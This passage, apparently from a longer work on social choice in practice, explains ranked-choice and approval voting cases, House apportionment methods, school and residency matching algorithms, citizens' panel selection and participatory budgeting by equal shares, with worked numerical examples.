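The same three candidates ran again that November, along with a fourth who received very few votes. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, according to *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023). Party loyalties had strengthened. The share of Peltola's supporters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62 to 42 percent, and the share of Begich's supporters who ranked Peltola above Palin fell from 29 to 12 percent. Begich defeated Peltola in 2024 under the same rule, by 51.3 percent to 48.7.

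Palin was the first to sign a petition for repeal, days after her second defeat. Voters have now rejected repeal twice:

| Year | Question | For instant-runoff voting | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Adopt | 50.6% | |
| 2024 | Repeal | 50.1% | 743 votes |
| 2026 | Repeal | 53.5% | 18,655 votes |

The 2024 margin comes from KTOO's *The recount is over. Alaska will keep ranked choice voting* (2024). In the recount, officials rescanned the ballots and hand-counted at least 5 percent of those in each state House district, and the margin changed by only six votes. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) reports the 2026 figures, which are from the unofficial count of 13 November.

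The arguments in 2026 were mostly about confusion and manipulation. WXXI News' *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026) reports that the four finalists for the US Senate included the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, and an independent also called Dan Sullivan. Republicans suspected that Democrats had recruited the second man to take votes from the first, which Democrats denied. Supporters of ranked choice voting replied that people who were unsure could rank both. This helps only voters who use their rankings, because a ballot that marks only the wrong Sullivan stops counting when he is eliminated.

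Disputes also arose over which candidates should stay in the race. The Los Angeles Times' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries, ranked voting* (2026) reports that parties and campaigns have sometimes pressed lower-placed finalists to withdraw. In the governor's race, the Democrat Tom Begich withdrew even though he had come second in the primary. A ranked ballot should reduce the need for such withdrawals, but campaigns still ask for them, evidently because they don't fully trust it.

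It is hard to tell how much the referendum reveals about opinions of instant-runoff voting itself, because the measure would also have ended the open primary and some rules on disclosing campaign donors. Opponents of repeal also had more money. By late October, they had raised $10.4 million, while the main group in favour had raised nearly $2.6 million, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026). Reformers have mostly lost elsewhere. In 2024, voters in several states rejected similar proposals, though Washington, D.C., approved one.

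### Fargo

Fargo, North Dakota, was the first American city to adopt approval voting, the theorists' favourite in 2010. About 64 percent of its voters supported the change in 2018, and the city first used it in 2020.

Approval voting needs only a small change to an ordinary ballot and is easy to count, but the same voter rankings can produce different winners depending on how many candidates people approve. If everyone in the 100-voter election approves only their favourite, L wins with 40 votes. If everyone approves their top two, C wins with 100. If only C's supporters approve a second candidate, R wins with 60.

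North Dakota ended Fargo's use of approval voting, although the city's residents had not voted to repeal it. In 2023, the state legislature passed a ban on both approval voting and ranked-choice voting, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it. The legislature passed another ban in 2025, and Burgum's successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed it.

### Debian

Governments have hardly ever used rules that always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, though Marquette, Michigan, used one such rule, Nanson's method, in the 1920s. Private organisations have been more willing to use them. The best-known example is Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. Its roughly one thousand developers elect a leader every year and vote on policy. Since 2003 they have used a method devised by Markus Schulze.

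If there is a cycle among three candidates, Schulze's method in effect ignores the weakest of the three head-to-head results. One version of the method treats the win with the smallest margin as the weakest. In the Minneapolis council election that had a cycle, that was Worlobah's 15-vote win over Arab, and ignoring it leaves Arab undefeated, so Arab wins. Debian's version treats the win with the fewest votes behind it as the weakest. That was Gordon's win over Worlobah, which had about 3,710 votes behind it, while each of the other wins had more than 4,000, so Worlobah would win. The two versions can differ because many voters left candidates unranked.

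These details seldom change the winner. Todd and Volić compared Schulze's method with two other established Condorcet rules in 16 American and Scottish elections that had no Condorcet winner. All three rules chose the same winner in 14 of the elections, and the other two elections involved ties.

Debian avoids most of the obstacles that a city faces. Its members vote by email, a computer counts the ballots, and the project publishes them so that anyone can repeat the count without learning who cast which ballot. The voters are comfortable with algorithms, and no political party depends on the old rule. But technical organisations don't always keep such methods. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Schulze's method for some of its board elections from 2008 but had replaced it by 2013.

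### Giving reasons for a decision

Riker concluded from the theorems that elections can't reveal the will of the people. The political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn draw a more hopeful conclusion in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014). If some rule had every property people want, a group could apply it without having to defend the result. Since no such rule exists, every way of deciding gives up something a reasonable person could value. Those who decide therefore owe the others an explanation, and providing it is a large part of what institutions are for. Courts publish opinions, agencies explain their regulations and legislators debate in public. On Patty and Penn's account, a decision is legitimate if those who made it can justify it by a series of reasons that follow from a principle they have stated.

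A city council can't prove that approval voting is the best rule, but it can explain that it wants a simple ballot and a count that is easy to check, and that it accepts some risk of passing over a Condorcet winner. Residents can then argue about whether those are the right priorities.

One objection is that reasons are too easy to find. In the university department whose preferences formed a cycle, majorities preferred "yes" over leaving the decision to the dean, the dean over "no", and "no" over "yes", so the chair could defend any of the three by citing a majority. Patty and Penn accept that more than one decision can be legitimate, but the chair could still pick the one he wanted and look for a reason afterwards. Requiring him to announce his principle and the order of votes in advance would help, provided he couldn't predict the result.

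The theorems may also be less important to the argument than Patty and Penn suggest. Most elections have a Condorcet winner, and people who lose to one still want to know why they should accept the result. Alaska's August 2022 ballots contained no cycle, yet Begich's supporters had good reason to ask why the state used a rule that eliminated him first.

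## Allocating seats and assigning people to places

Theory has had more influence in two fields other than elections: dividing a legislature's seats among states or parties, and assigning people to places such as schools and hospital jobs. In both, mathematicians and economists have designed rules that governments and professional bodies use.

### The Alabama paradox

The United States Constitution gives states seats in the House of Representatives in proportion to their populations, but a state's exact share, called its *quota*, is almost never a whole number. The quota is the state's fraction of the national population multiplied by the number of seats. The earliest proposed rule, according to *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* (2019), was the *largest-remainder method*, which Americans call Hamilton's method. It rounds each state's quota down, then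 gives one leftover seat each to the states whose quotas have the largest fractional parts.

After the 1880 census, the chief clerk of the Census Office, C. W. Seaton, used this method to work out the result for every House size from 275 to 350 seats. He found a problem between 299 and 300:

| State | Quota (299 seats) | Seats | Quota (300 seats) | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 7.646 | 8 | 7.671 | 7 |
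| Texas | 9.640 | 9 | 9.672 | 10 |
| Illinois | 18.640 | 18 | 18.702 | 19 |

Alabama would lose a seat because the House had grown by one seat. The extra seat raises every state's quota by a third of a percent, which adds more to a large quota than to a small one, so the fractional parts of Texas's and Illinois's quotas overtake Alabama's. Congress avoided the issue by choosing 325 seats, a size at which the main rival methods agreed.

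The method also has a *population paradox*, in which a state loses a seat to another state that is growing more slowly. Virginia would have lost a seat to Maine this way around 1900.

### Divisor methods

A *divisor method* avoids both paradoxes. Officials choose a number of people per seat (the divisor), divide each state's population by it and round the results. If the results add up to too many or too few seats, they adjust the divisor until the total is right.

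Adding a seat to the House can only lower the divisor, so no state's result falls. The population paradox can't occur either. If one state loses a seat while another gains one, the first state's result must have fallen and the second's risen. Both states' populations are divided by the same number, so the first state must have shrunk relative to the second.

*Inverse optimization for divisor methods of apportionment* (2026) lists five well-known divisor methods, which differ only in when they round up from $x$ seats to $x+1$.

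| Method | Rounding point | Rounding point between 1 and 2 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | $x$ | 1 |
| Dean | $x(x+1)/(x+\frac12)$ | 1.333 |
| Hill | $\sqrt{x(x+1)}$ | 1.414 |
| Webster | $x+\frac12$ | 1.5 |
| Jefferson | $x+1$ | 2 |

Lower rounding points tend to favour small states.

The House has used Hill's method, usually called Huntington–Hill, since 1941. In practice, officials give every state one seat and then hand out the others one at a time. Each goes to the state with the highest value of

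$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{n(n+1)}},$$

where $p$ is the state's population and $n$ is the number of seats it already has. Suppose three states share ten seats:

| State | Population (thousands) | 2nd seat | 3rd seat | 4th seat | 5th seat | 6th seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 533 | 376.9 | 217.6 | 153.9 | 119.2 | 97.3 |
| B | 322 | 227.7 | 131.5 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 58.8 |
| C | 145 | 102.5 | 59.2 | 41.9 | 32.4 | 26.5 |

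After each state gets its first seat, the remaining seven go to the seven highest numbers in the table. A ends up with five seats, B with three and C with two. C gets the last seat because its 102.5 is higher than A's 97.3.

The square root comes from comparing the number of people per seat. If C gets the last seat, A has 106,600 people per seat and C has 72,500, a difference of 47 percent. If A gets it, C has 145,000 and A has 88,800, a difference of 63 percent. In general, suppose A has $m$ seats, C has $n$, and one is left. Giving it to C makes the ratio between them smaller than giving it to A would if

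$$\frac{p_A/m}{p_C/(n+1)}<\frac{p_C/n}{p_A/(m+1)},$$

which simplifies to $p_C/\sqrt{n(n+1)}>p_A/\sqrt{m(m+1)}$.

Webster's method would give the seat to A because it minimises the absolute gap in seats per person. That gap is 4.41 seats per million people if C gets the last seat and 4.36 if A does. Both measures of inequality are sensible, but they lead to different allocations here.

Because of this difference, Huntington–Hill gave Arkansas a seat in 1941 that Webster's method would have given to Michigan. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had endorsed Huntington–Hill in 1929, but Congress voted on the method largely along party lines, and the Democrats could count on winning the seat in Arkansas.

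### Balinski and Young's theorem

Divisor methods can give a state more or fewer seats than its quota seems to justify. In 1832, for example, New York had a quota of 38.59, and Jefferson's method gave it 40 seats. Michel Balinski and H. Peyton Young proved that this is the price of avoiding the population paradox. Their theorem concerns two conditions:

- Staying within the quota: every state gets its quota rounded either down or up.
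- Population monotonicity: a state that grows relative to another never loses seats while the other gains them. In symbols, if populations change from $p$ to $p'$ and seats from $a$ to $a'$, and $p'_i/p'_j>p_i/p_j$, then it can't happen that $a'_i<a_i$ and $a'_j>a_j$.

If there are at least four states and at least three more seats than states, no method that treats all states alike can always satisfy both conditions.

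An example with four states and seven seats shows why. In both censuses, the total population is 700, so each seat represents 100 people.

| State | First census | Seats | Second census | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 502 | At least 5 | 399 | At most 4 |
| B | 66 | 0 or 1 | 199 | At most 2 |
| C | 66 | 0 or 1 | 50 | 0 or 1 |
| D | 66 | 0 | 52 | 1 |

In the first census, A's quota is 5.02, so it gets at least five seats. That leaves at most two for the other three states, so one of them, say D, gets nothing. In the second census, A and B can have at most six seats between them, so C or D must get one, and D has the better claim because it is larger. So A loses a seat and D gains one, even though D's population fell by 21.2 percent and A's by only 20.5 percent.

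Balinski and Young had earlier devised a *quota method*, which stays within the quota and avoids the Alabama paradox but still allows the population paradox. Congress had given up the quota guarantee by 1911, decades before the theorem, when it used Webster's method. Quota violations are rare in practice even without the guarantee. Balinski and Young estimated that Huntington–Hill would break the quota in about three apportionments out of a thousand, and Webster's method in fewer than one.

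States still complain about how House seats are allocated. Montana sued after it lost one of its two seats following the 1990 census, because Dean's method would have let it keep both. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1992 that Congress was entitled to choose the method.

### Zurich's two-way method

Many legislatures need to divide seats among parties and districts at the same time. If each district allocates its own seats, a party with modest support everywhere may win nothing. Suppose a city has three districts with two seats each:

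| District | Votes for the large party | Votes for the small party |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 78 | 22 |
| 3 | 95 | 30 |

Under Webster's method, the large party wins both seats in every district, although the small party has 22 percent of the city's votes.

*Biproportional* methods first divide the seats between the parties across the whole city. Here, Webster's method gives the large party five of the six seats and the small party one. Each party then divides its seats among the districts. The small party's seat goes to district 3, where it has the most votes. The large party gets two seats in district 1, one in district 2 and two in district 3. But this gives district 3 three seats in total and district 2 only one.

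To correct the totals, officials multiply all the votes in a district by the same factor, as *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) explains. A factor of 0.8 in district 3 reduces the large party's votes there to 76 and the small party's to 24. The small party keeps its seat there, but the large party now gets only one seat in district 3 and two in district 2. Every district then has two seats, and each party has the number of seats its citywide vote earned.

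*Proportionality in Multiple Dimensions to Design Electoral Systems* (2024) traces the idea to work by Balinski and Gabrielle Demange in 1989. After Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the city of Zurich's small districts unfairly disadvantaged some voters, the authorities turned to the German mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who adapted Balinski's approach. The city first used the new method in 2006, and the canton of Zurich followed in 2007. Other cantons, including Schaffhausen, Aargau, Zug, Nidwalden and Schwyz, later adopted it.

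Results in a single district can look strange. In the example, the small party has 24 percent of the votes in district 3 but half of the district's seats. A voter there has reason to object, but the only way to meet the objection without changing the districts is to take away the party's only seat in the city.

### Deferred acceptance

Economists have had similar success in assigning people to places. The best-known procedure is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied formally in 1962. Suppose three students apply to three schools that have one place each. Each student ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order for the students, based for example on who lives nearby.

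| Student | Preferences |
|---|---|
| Hana | Oak, Elm, Pine |
| Ivan | Elm, Oak, Pine |
| Jo | Elm, Oak, Pine |

| School | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Elm | Hana, Jo, Ivan |
| Oak | Ivan, Hana, Jo |
| Pine | Hana, Ivan, Jo |

Students apply to their favourite school, and each school provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. Rejected students then apply to the next school on their list.

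1. Hana applies to Oak, and Ivan and Jo apply to Elm. Elm keeps Jo and rejects Ivan.
2. Ivan applies to Oak, which keeps him and rejects Hana.
3. Hana applies to Elm, which keeps her and rejects Jo.
4. Jo applies to Oak, which keeps Ivan and rejects her.
5. Jo applies to Pine and gets in.

Hana therefore goes to Elm, Ivan to Oak and Jo to Pine. The result is *stable*, meaning that no student prefers another school that has a free place or has admitted somebody with lower priority. The procedure always gives a stable result, because a student who prefers another school has applied there and been turned down. That school was full of higher-priority students at the time, and afterwards it replaced them only with students of even higher priority.

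Deferred acceptance also gives every student the best school they could have in any stable assignment. Students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, because a school treats an application the same way wherever the student ranked it.

However, stability can rule out swaps that students want. Hana and Ivan would both rather swap schools, and Jo would still be at Pine if they did. But the new assignment would be unstable, because Ivan would be at Elm, which Jo prefers to Pine and where Jo has higher priority than Ivan.

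Another procedure, *top trading cycles*, allows the swap. Each student points to their favourite school and each school points to its highest-priority student. Hana points to Oak, Oak to Ivan, Ivan to Elm and Elm to Hana, which forms a loop, so Hana gets Oak and Ivan gets Elm. Under this rule too, students can't gain by misreporting their preferences, and no change could help one student without hurting another. No rule can guarantee both this kind of efficiency and stability, because in this example the only stable assignment is the one that Hana and Ivan want to change.

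### Boston's schools

Until 2005, Boston used a rule that tried to give as many students as possible their first choice. Each school first admitted students who had ranked it first, in order of priority, and every admission was final. If the school had places left, it considered students who had ranked it second, then third, and so on.

In the example, Oak would admit Hana and Elm would admit Jo. Ivan's second choice, Oak, would then be full, so he would end up at Pine despite having top priority at Oak. He could have got into Oak by ranking it first. Hana would then have ended up at Pine, despite her top priority at Elm.

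Boston's own guide advised parents to consider less popular schools if they wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice". A parents' group in the west of the city recommended either ranking an undersubscribed school first or ranking a popular school first and a safe one second.

School officials wanted evidence that parents were really doing this, and gave economists their records. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) report that in applications for 2001–02, 151 families ranked the Lyndon elementary school first but only 45 ranked it second. First-choice applicants filled its 50 places, so anybody who ranked it second had no chance. The drop could partly reflect real preferences, but it was far steeper than at other schools in the area.

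Other families seem not to have understood the system. At Young Achievers, a popular school with 38 places, 79 families wasted their second choice in the same way. Among elementary applicants who ranked oversubscribed schools first and second and had no special priority at their first choice, 29 percent got into none of the schools they listed.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues then reran the assignment for 159 unassigned elementary applicants, each time removing oversubscribed schools from the top of one child's list. In 64 percent of cases, the child would have got another school on the list. These children couldn't all have gained at once, because a place given to one may be taken from another, but the result shows how much depended on knowing how to rank schools strategically.

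This unfairness was one of the most persuasive arguments for change. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, said a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise well. At a public hearing, a father who had helped draft the old assignment process described having to tell other parents, "don't make your first choice your first choice". In July 2005, the School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance.

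A local task force had earlier recommended top trading cycles. Payzant objected that some priorities, such as those for siblings, shouldn't be tradable, and that the procedure would be harder to explain. The city also had to prepare for a drop in the share of applicants getting their stated first choice. Using the lists families had submitted under the old rule, the economists calculated that this share would fall from 77.9 percent to 73.7 percent for elementary applicants under deferred acceptance. But the higher figure overstated how many children got the school their parents most wanted, because some parents had listed a safe school first.

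The new rule started in 2006, so these records don't show how parents behaved under it. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that not everyone stops strategising. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied graduate applicants who had been told repeatedly that honesty was safe under deferred acceptance. Many still ranked an unfunded place above a funded one on the same programme, although the funding came with no conditions. Weaker applicants were more likely to do this. This may have done them little harm if they had no chance of funding anyway, but it shows that a strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee honest answers.

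Boston's reform left another problem in place. Children living near a school had priority for half its places, but the priority made almost no difference because the computer filled that half first. Those places went to the nearby children with the best lottery numbers, so the other nearby children had to compete for the remaining places with poor numbers. Researchers eventually noticed this, and the city dropped the priority in 2013.

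### Matching doctors to hospitals

American hospitals once competed for new doctors by hiring them earlier and earlier. By the 1940s, medical students were typically signing contracts two years before they started work. In the early 1950s, the profession set up a clearing house, now called the National Resident Matching Program, which collects rankings from students and hospitals. Its method was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers.

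When there is more than one stable result, the side that proposes gets the one it likes best, so having hospitals propose favours hospitals. In the mid-1990s, student groups and Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen complained about this, and advisers reported that students were discussing how to game the system.

The matching programme commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants propose. Roth and Peranson, who designed it, describe the work in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). The main difficulty was couples who want jobs near each other. If one partner loses a provisional place, the other may have to give theirs up. The hospital that loses the second partner may already have rejected someone it would now want. With couples, a stable result may not exist. The new algorithm adds couples after everyone else and goes back to repair any instability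 they cause. It found a stable result in every test on past data.

Roth and Peranson also calculated how many applicants could have gained by leaving programmes off the end of their lists. Under the old algorithm, an applicant who turned down a hospital could set off a chain of offers that brought them a better one, but they could also end up without a job.

| Year | Applicants | Could gain under the old algorithm (at most) | Could gain under the new algorithm (at most) |
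|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 |

The choice of algorithm affected very few people. Across the five years, 91 applicants would have got a different result, and 65 of them would have preferred the new result. Hospitals could gain by misreporting under either algorithm, but only in a few cases.

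The numbers are small because applicants interview at only a few hospitals. In simulations with unrelated preferences, if 1,000 applicants could interview everywhere, more than 90 percent would get different results from the two algorithms. With 15 interviews each and more than 10,000 jobs, fewer than 0.1 percent would. The simulations also make it unlikely that applicants had exploited most of the opportunities before submitting the lists in the table.

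Parents in Boston had good reason to strategise, but medical students had very little. The medical matching programme adopted the new algorithm anyway and first used it in 1998. Supporters argued that the change could matter a great deal to the few applicants it affected, who might end up in Seattle instead of Miami, and that the programme needed to keep students' trust.

### Why the theorems cause less trouble here

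The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that have to work for every possible ranking of the outcomes. In school assignment, an outcome is a complete list of who goes where. Hana, Ivan and Jo can fill the three schools in six ways, but Hana cares only about which school she attends, so for her the six outcomes form three pairs of equally good ones. This restriction on preferences makes a strategyproof rule possible without a dictator. The restriction is only approximately true, since children often want to go to school with their friends. When couples in the medical match care about each other's jobs, no algorithm can both find a stable result whenever one exists and ensure that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

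Seat allocation avoids the problem more completely, because officials count people instead of asking for preferences. Politicians can still act strategically when they choose the method, as they did in 1941.

It also helps that a single authority runs each process. Boston's School Committee could replace the old rule in one vote, and its members did not owe their positions to that rule, unlike politicians asked to change how they are elected.

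Some failures are easier to see than others. Anyone could see the Alabama paradox in Seaton's table, and hospitals knew they were hiring students two years early. Boston's problem was harder to spot because most families appeared to get their first choice. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues compare the city to a patient with high blood pressure, a dangerous disease with no obvious symptoms.

Finally, people largely agree on the aim. Few Americans dispute that House seats should follow population, whereas voters in an election disagree about who should win. But people still have to make some choices that no algorithm can make. Deferred acceptance respects whatever priorities a city sets, so someone has to decide whether a child with a sister at the school should come before a child who lives next door.

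## Selecting citizens' panels and dividing public budgets

Congress was already struggling to assign seats, and the medical profession to fill jobs, when theorists offered to help. More recently, computer scientists who study social choice have designed procedures for two newer practices, choosing a panel of citizens by lot and letting residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget.

### Quotas and equal chances

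A citizens' panel, or citizens' assembly, is a group of randomly chosen people who study a policy question, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random, and typically only 2 to 5 percent volunteer. Volunteers differ from the population (more of them have degrees, for instance), so organisers set quotas. A 40-person panel might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and other characteristics.

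Quotas conflict with another attraction of a lottery, the equal chance it gives everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers have degrees, and a panel of ten needs five people with degrees and five without. The chance of selection then averages 6.25 percent for volunteers with degrees and 25 percent for the others, whatever method the organisers use. But when quotas cover several characteristics at once, many different lotteries satisfy them, and some are much fairer than others.

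Suppose eight people volunteer for a panel of two that must have one woman and one man, and one person with a degree and one without.

| Volunteers | Number | Chance for each if all permitted pairs are equally likely | Chance for each under the fairest lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 4 | 22% | 20% |
| Men without a degree | 2 | 44% | 40% |
| Women without a degree | 1 | 11% | 20% |
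| Men with a degree | 1 | 11% | 20% |

A woman with a degree can serve only with a man without one, which allows eight pairs. The woman without a degree can serve only with the man who has one, so a random draw from the nine permitted pairs selects these two 11 percent of the time. Giving their pair a probability of 20 percent raises the lowest chance to 20 percent. A higher probability would leave the four women with degrees less than 80 percent to share, so at least one of them would have a chance below 20 percent.

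### Choosing the lottery first

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, present an algorithm called LEXIMIN that finds the fairest lottery before anyone draws a panel. If $\lambda_P$ is the probability of drawing panel $P$, volunteer $i$ has the chance

$$\pi_i=\sum_{P\ni i}\lambda_P.$$

LEXIMIN considers only panels that meet the quotas. It applies the leximin rule to people's chances of selection instead of their welfare, raising the lowest $\pi_i$ as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the example, the first step gives six people a 20 percent chance but could leave one of the two men without degrees with 20 percent and the other with 60. The later steps give each of them 40 percent.

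A real pool has far too many permitted panels to list, but a fair lottery needs only a few of them. In the example, five of the nine pairs are enough, each with a probability of 20 percent. LEXIMIN starts with a small set of panels and finds the fairest lottery over those panels. It then finds the permitted panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it to the set, and repeats until no other panel would help.

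The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, previously used a method that Flanigan and colleagues call LEGACY. It picked people one at a time, at random from those who seemed unlikely to cause trouble with the quotas later. This usually produced a valid panel, but nobody controlled individual chances. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two methods on data from ten real panels. Five of them show the range of results:

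| Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance under LEGACY (at most) | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

The last panel was an exception because its quotas ruled out few combinations. Across the ten panels, between 13 and 56 percent of volunteers had a lower chance of being selected under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

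LEGACY mostly passed over people whose characteristics were all common among the volunteers. Even if such people volunteer more often, this can't even out their overall chance of serving, because their chance of selection from the pool was typically less than a hundredth of the average. They would have to volunteer 100 times as often as other people to make up for it, which is impossible when the average response rate is at least 2 percent.

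LEXIMIN equalises chances only among people who volunteer. Quotas can correct for education or age, but a panel that meets them may still be unusually interested in politics, because people who aren't interested tend to ignore the invitation.

### Transparency and false answers

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels, and organisations in Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the United States had also adopted it. The public finds it hard to trust a lottery run only inside a computer, so for a panel in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers turn the result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew the three digits live. Volunteers could check their own chances by looking up how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

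Volunteers can also lie about themselves. If the man with a degree in the example claims not to have one, there appear to be three men without degrees, and his chance of being chosen rises from 20 to 33 percent. The woman without a degree can no longer serve, because no permitted pair includes her. If he is chosen, the panel will have two graduates, although it appears to meet the quotas. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, look for ways to make selection fair, transparent and resistant to such lies at the same time.

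Another approach, studied by de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) in *Maximally Random Sortition*, is to spread probability as evenly as possible over the permitted panels. With no other requirement, this makes every permitted panel equally likely, which gives two people in the example only an 11 percent chance of being chosen. A second version fixes each person's chance first. If it used LEXIMIN's chances, it would draw the pair that includes the woman without a degree 20 percent of the time and each of the other eight pairs 10 percent of the time. On data from real panels, de Azevedo and Gölz report good diversity across combinations of characteristics, such as young women without degrees, which separate quotas for age, sex and education don't guarantee. They have put one of their algorithms on a website for organisers.

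### Dividing a budget by equal shares

In *participatory budgeting*, a city sets aside money, and residents propose projects and vote on which to fund. It began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and Europe alone had more than 5,000 such schemes by 2019. Most cities go down the list of projects in order of votes and fund each one that still fits the budget.

Suppose 100 voters share a budget of 100. Sixty of them approve the same four sports projects, which cost 25 each, and the other 40 approve the same five arts projects, which cost 20 each. Funding the projects with the most votes spends the whole budget on sports.

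The *Method of Equal Shares*, which the computer scientists Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, gives each voter an equal share of the budget, in this case 1. Voters can spend this virtual money only on projects they approved. A project's supporters split its cost, and the city funds the project only if they have enough virtual money to cover it.

| Project funded | Cost | Each supporter pays | Left to each sports voter | Left to each arts voter |
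|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sports project | 25 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Second sports project | 25 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1 |
| First arts project | 20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Second arts project | 20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |

The sports voters have 10 left between them, not enough for a third project, and the arts voters have nothing left. The city therefore funds two projects for each group and leaves 10 unspent.

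In a real election, voters support overlapping sets of projects, so some supporters of a project may have less money left than others. They contribute what they have and the rest split the remaining cost. If $b_i$ is what voter $i$ has left, the largest payment for project $p$ is the number $\rho$ for which

$$\sum_{i\text{ supports }p}\min(b_i,\rho)=\mathrm{cost}(p).$$

One version of the method always funds the project with the smallest $\rho$. The version in *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on the designers' website, picks the project with the highest *effective vote count*, which equals $\mathrm{cost}(p)/\rho$. A supporter who pays the full $\rho$ counts as one vote, and a supporter who can afford only half of it counts as half a vote. The two versions give the same result in the example, but the first is more favorable to cheap projects.

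### What proportionality guarantees

The main guarantee is called *extended justified representation*. *An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) defines it for voters who approve or don't approve each project. Let $n$ be the number of voters and $b$ the budget. Take any group $S$ whose members all approve every project in some set $T$, and suppose the group is large enough to deserve the cost of that set:

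$$\frac{|S|}{n}\ge\frac{\mathrm{cost}(T)}{b}.$$

Then at least one member of $S$ must approve at least $|T|$ of the funded projects. The 40 arts voters make up 40 percent of the electorate, and two arts projects cost 40 percent of the budget. So at least one of these voters must approve at least two of the funded projects, whereas funding by vote totals gives the group none.

The promise to one member applies to every group that is large enough, so it is stronger than it may seem. Any 20 of the 40 arts voters deserve one project, so at least one of those 20 must get something. This means that no more than 19 of the 40 can end up with nothing.

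The promise holds under equal shares when a group's projects all cost the same. The arts voters can pay for a project at 0.50 each. As long as all of them can still do so and an arts project remains unfunded, the version that picks the smallest $\rho$ never charges any of them more than 0.50 for a project. An arts voter with fewer than two funded projects has therefore spent at most 0.50 and can afford to contribute to another, so the method can't stop until at least one arts voter has two.

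According to *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), equal shares is the only known rule that meets this guarantee for approval ballots and always runs in a reasonable time. The version based on effective votes measures a voter's satisfaction by the cost of the funded projects they approved. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) notes that this version meets a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a group to fall short by up to one project.

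### Leftover money

Every project in the example costs more than 10, so the city can't spend its leftover money on any of them. Real elections can leave much more unspent. In simulations with ballots from Warsaw, equal shares spent only 60 to 70 percent of the budget, and *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports average spending of 45 percent across real elections. This happens mainly because many people vote for only one or two projects, and if these lose, those voters' shares go unspent.

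The usual remedy is to raise voters' virtual shares slightly and rerun the method, repeatedly, until no other project fits or the next increase would push spending over the real budget. Suppose the arts projects cost 24 each instead of 20. The method first funds two sports projects and one arts project, for 74. When the shares reach 1.20, the arts voters have 48 and can afford a second project, bringing the total to 98. If the city instead spent the leftover 26 on the remaining project with the most votes, it would fund a third sports project.

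*Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* lists this second option among the alternatives but warns that it is less fair. A city can also save the leftover money for the following year or put it toward a flexible use, as Chicago did when it spent part of a participatory budget on filling potholes. Larger virtual shares also have a drawback, because people whose projects win can direct more than an equal part of the real budget while others direct none of it.

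Equal shares can also fail a large majority. Suppose 97 of 100 voters want one project that costs the whole budget of 100, and the other three want one that costs 3. The shares of the 97 add up to only 97, so only the small project is funded. Increasing everyone's share doesn't help, because the two projects together would cost 103. In the Polish district of Helenka, equal shares would similarly have left 97 percent of voters without a project. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* proposes a variant that lets supporters spend somewhat more than their shares.

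### The first cities

Three places used equal shares in 2023. Researchers recounted the ballots in each to see what funding by vote totals would have done.

| Place | Date | Budget | Voters | Projects funded | Under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieliczka, Poland | April | 1,000,000 złoty | 6,586 | 30 of 64 | 23 |
| Aarau, Switzerland | June | 50,000 francs | 1,703 | 17 of 33 | 7 |
| Świecie, Poland | September | 1,070,000 złoty | 2,553 | 17 of 22 | 9 |

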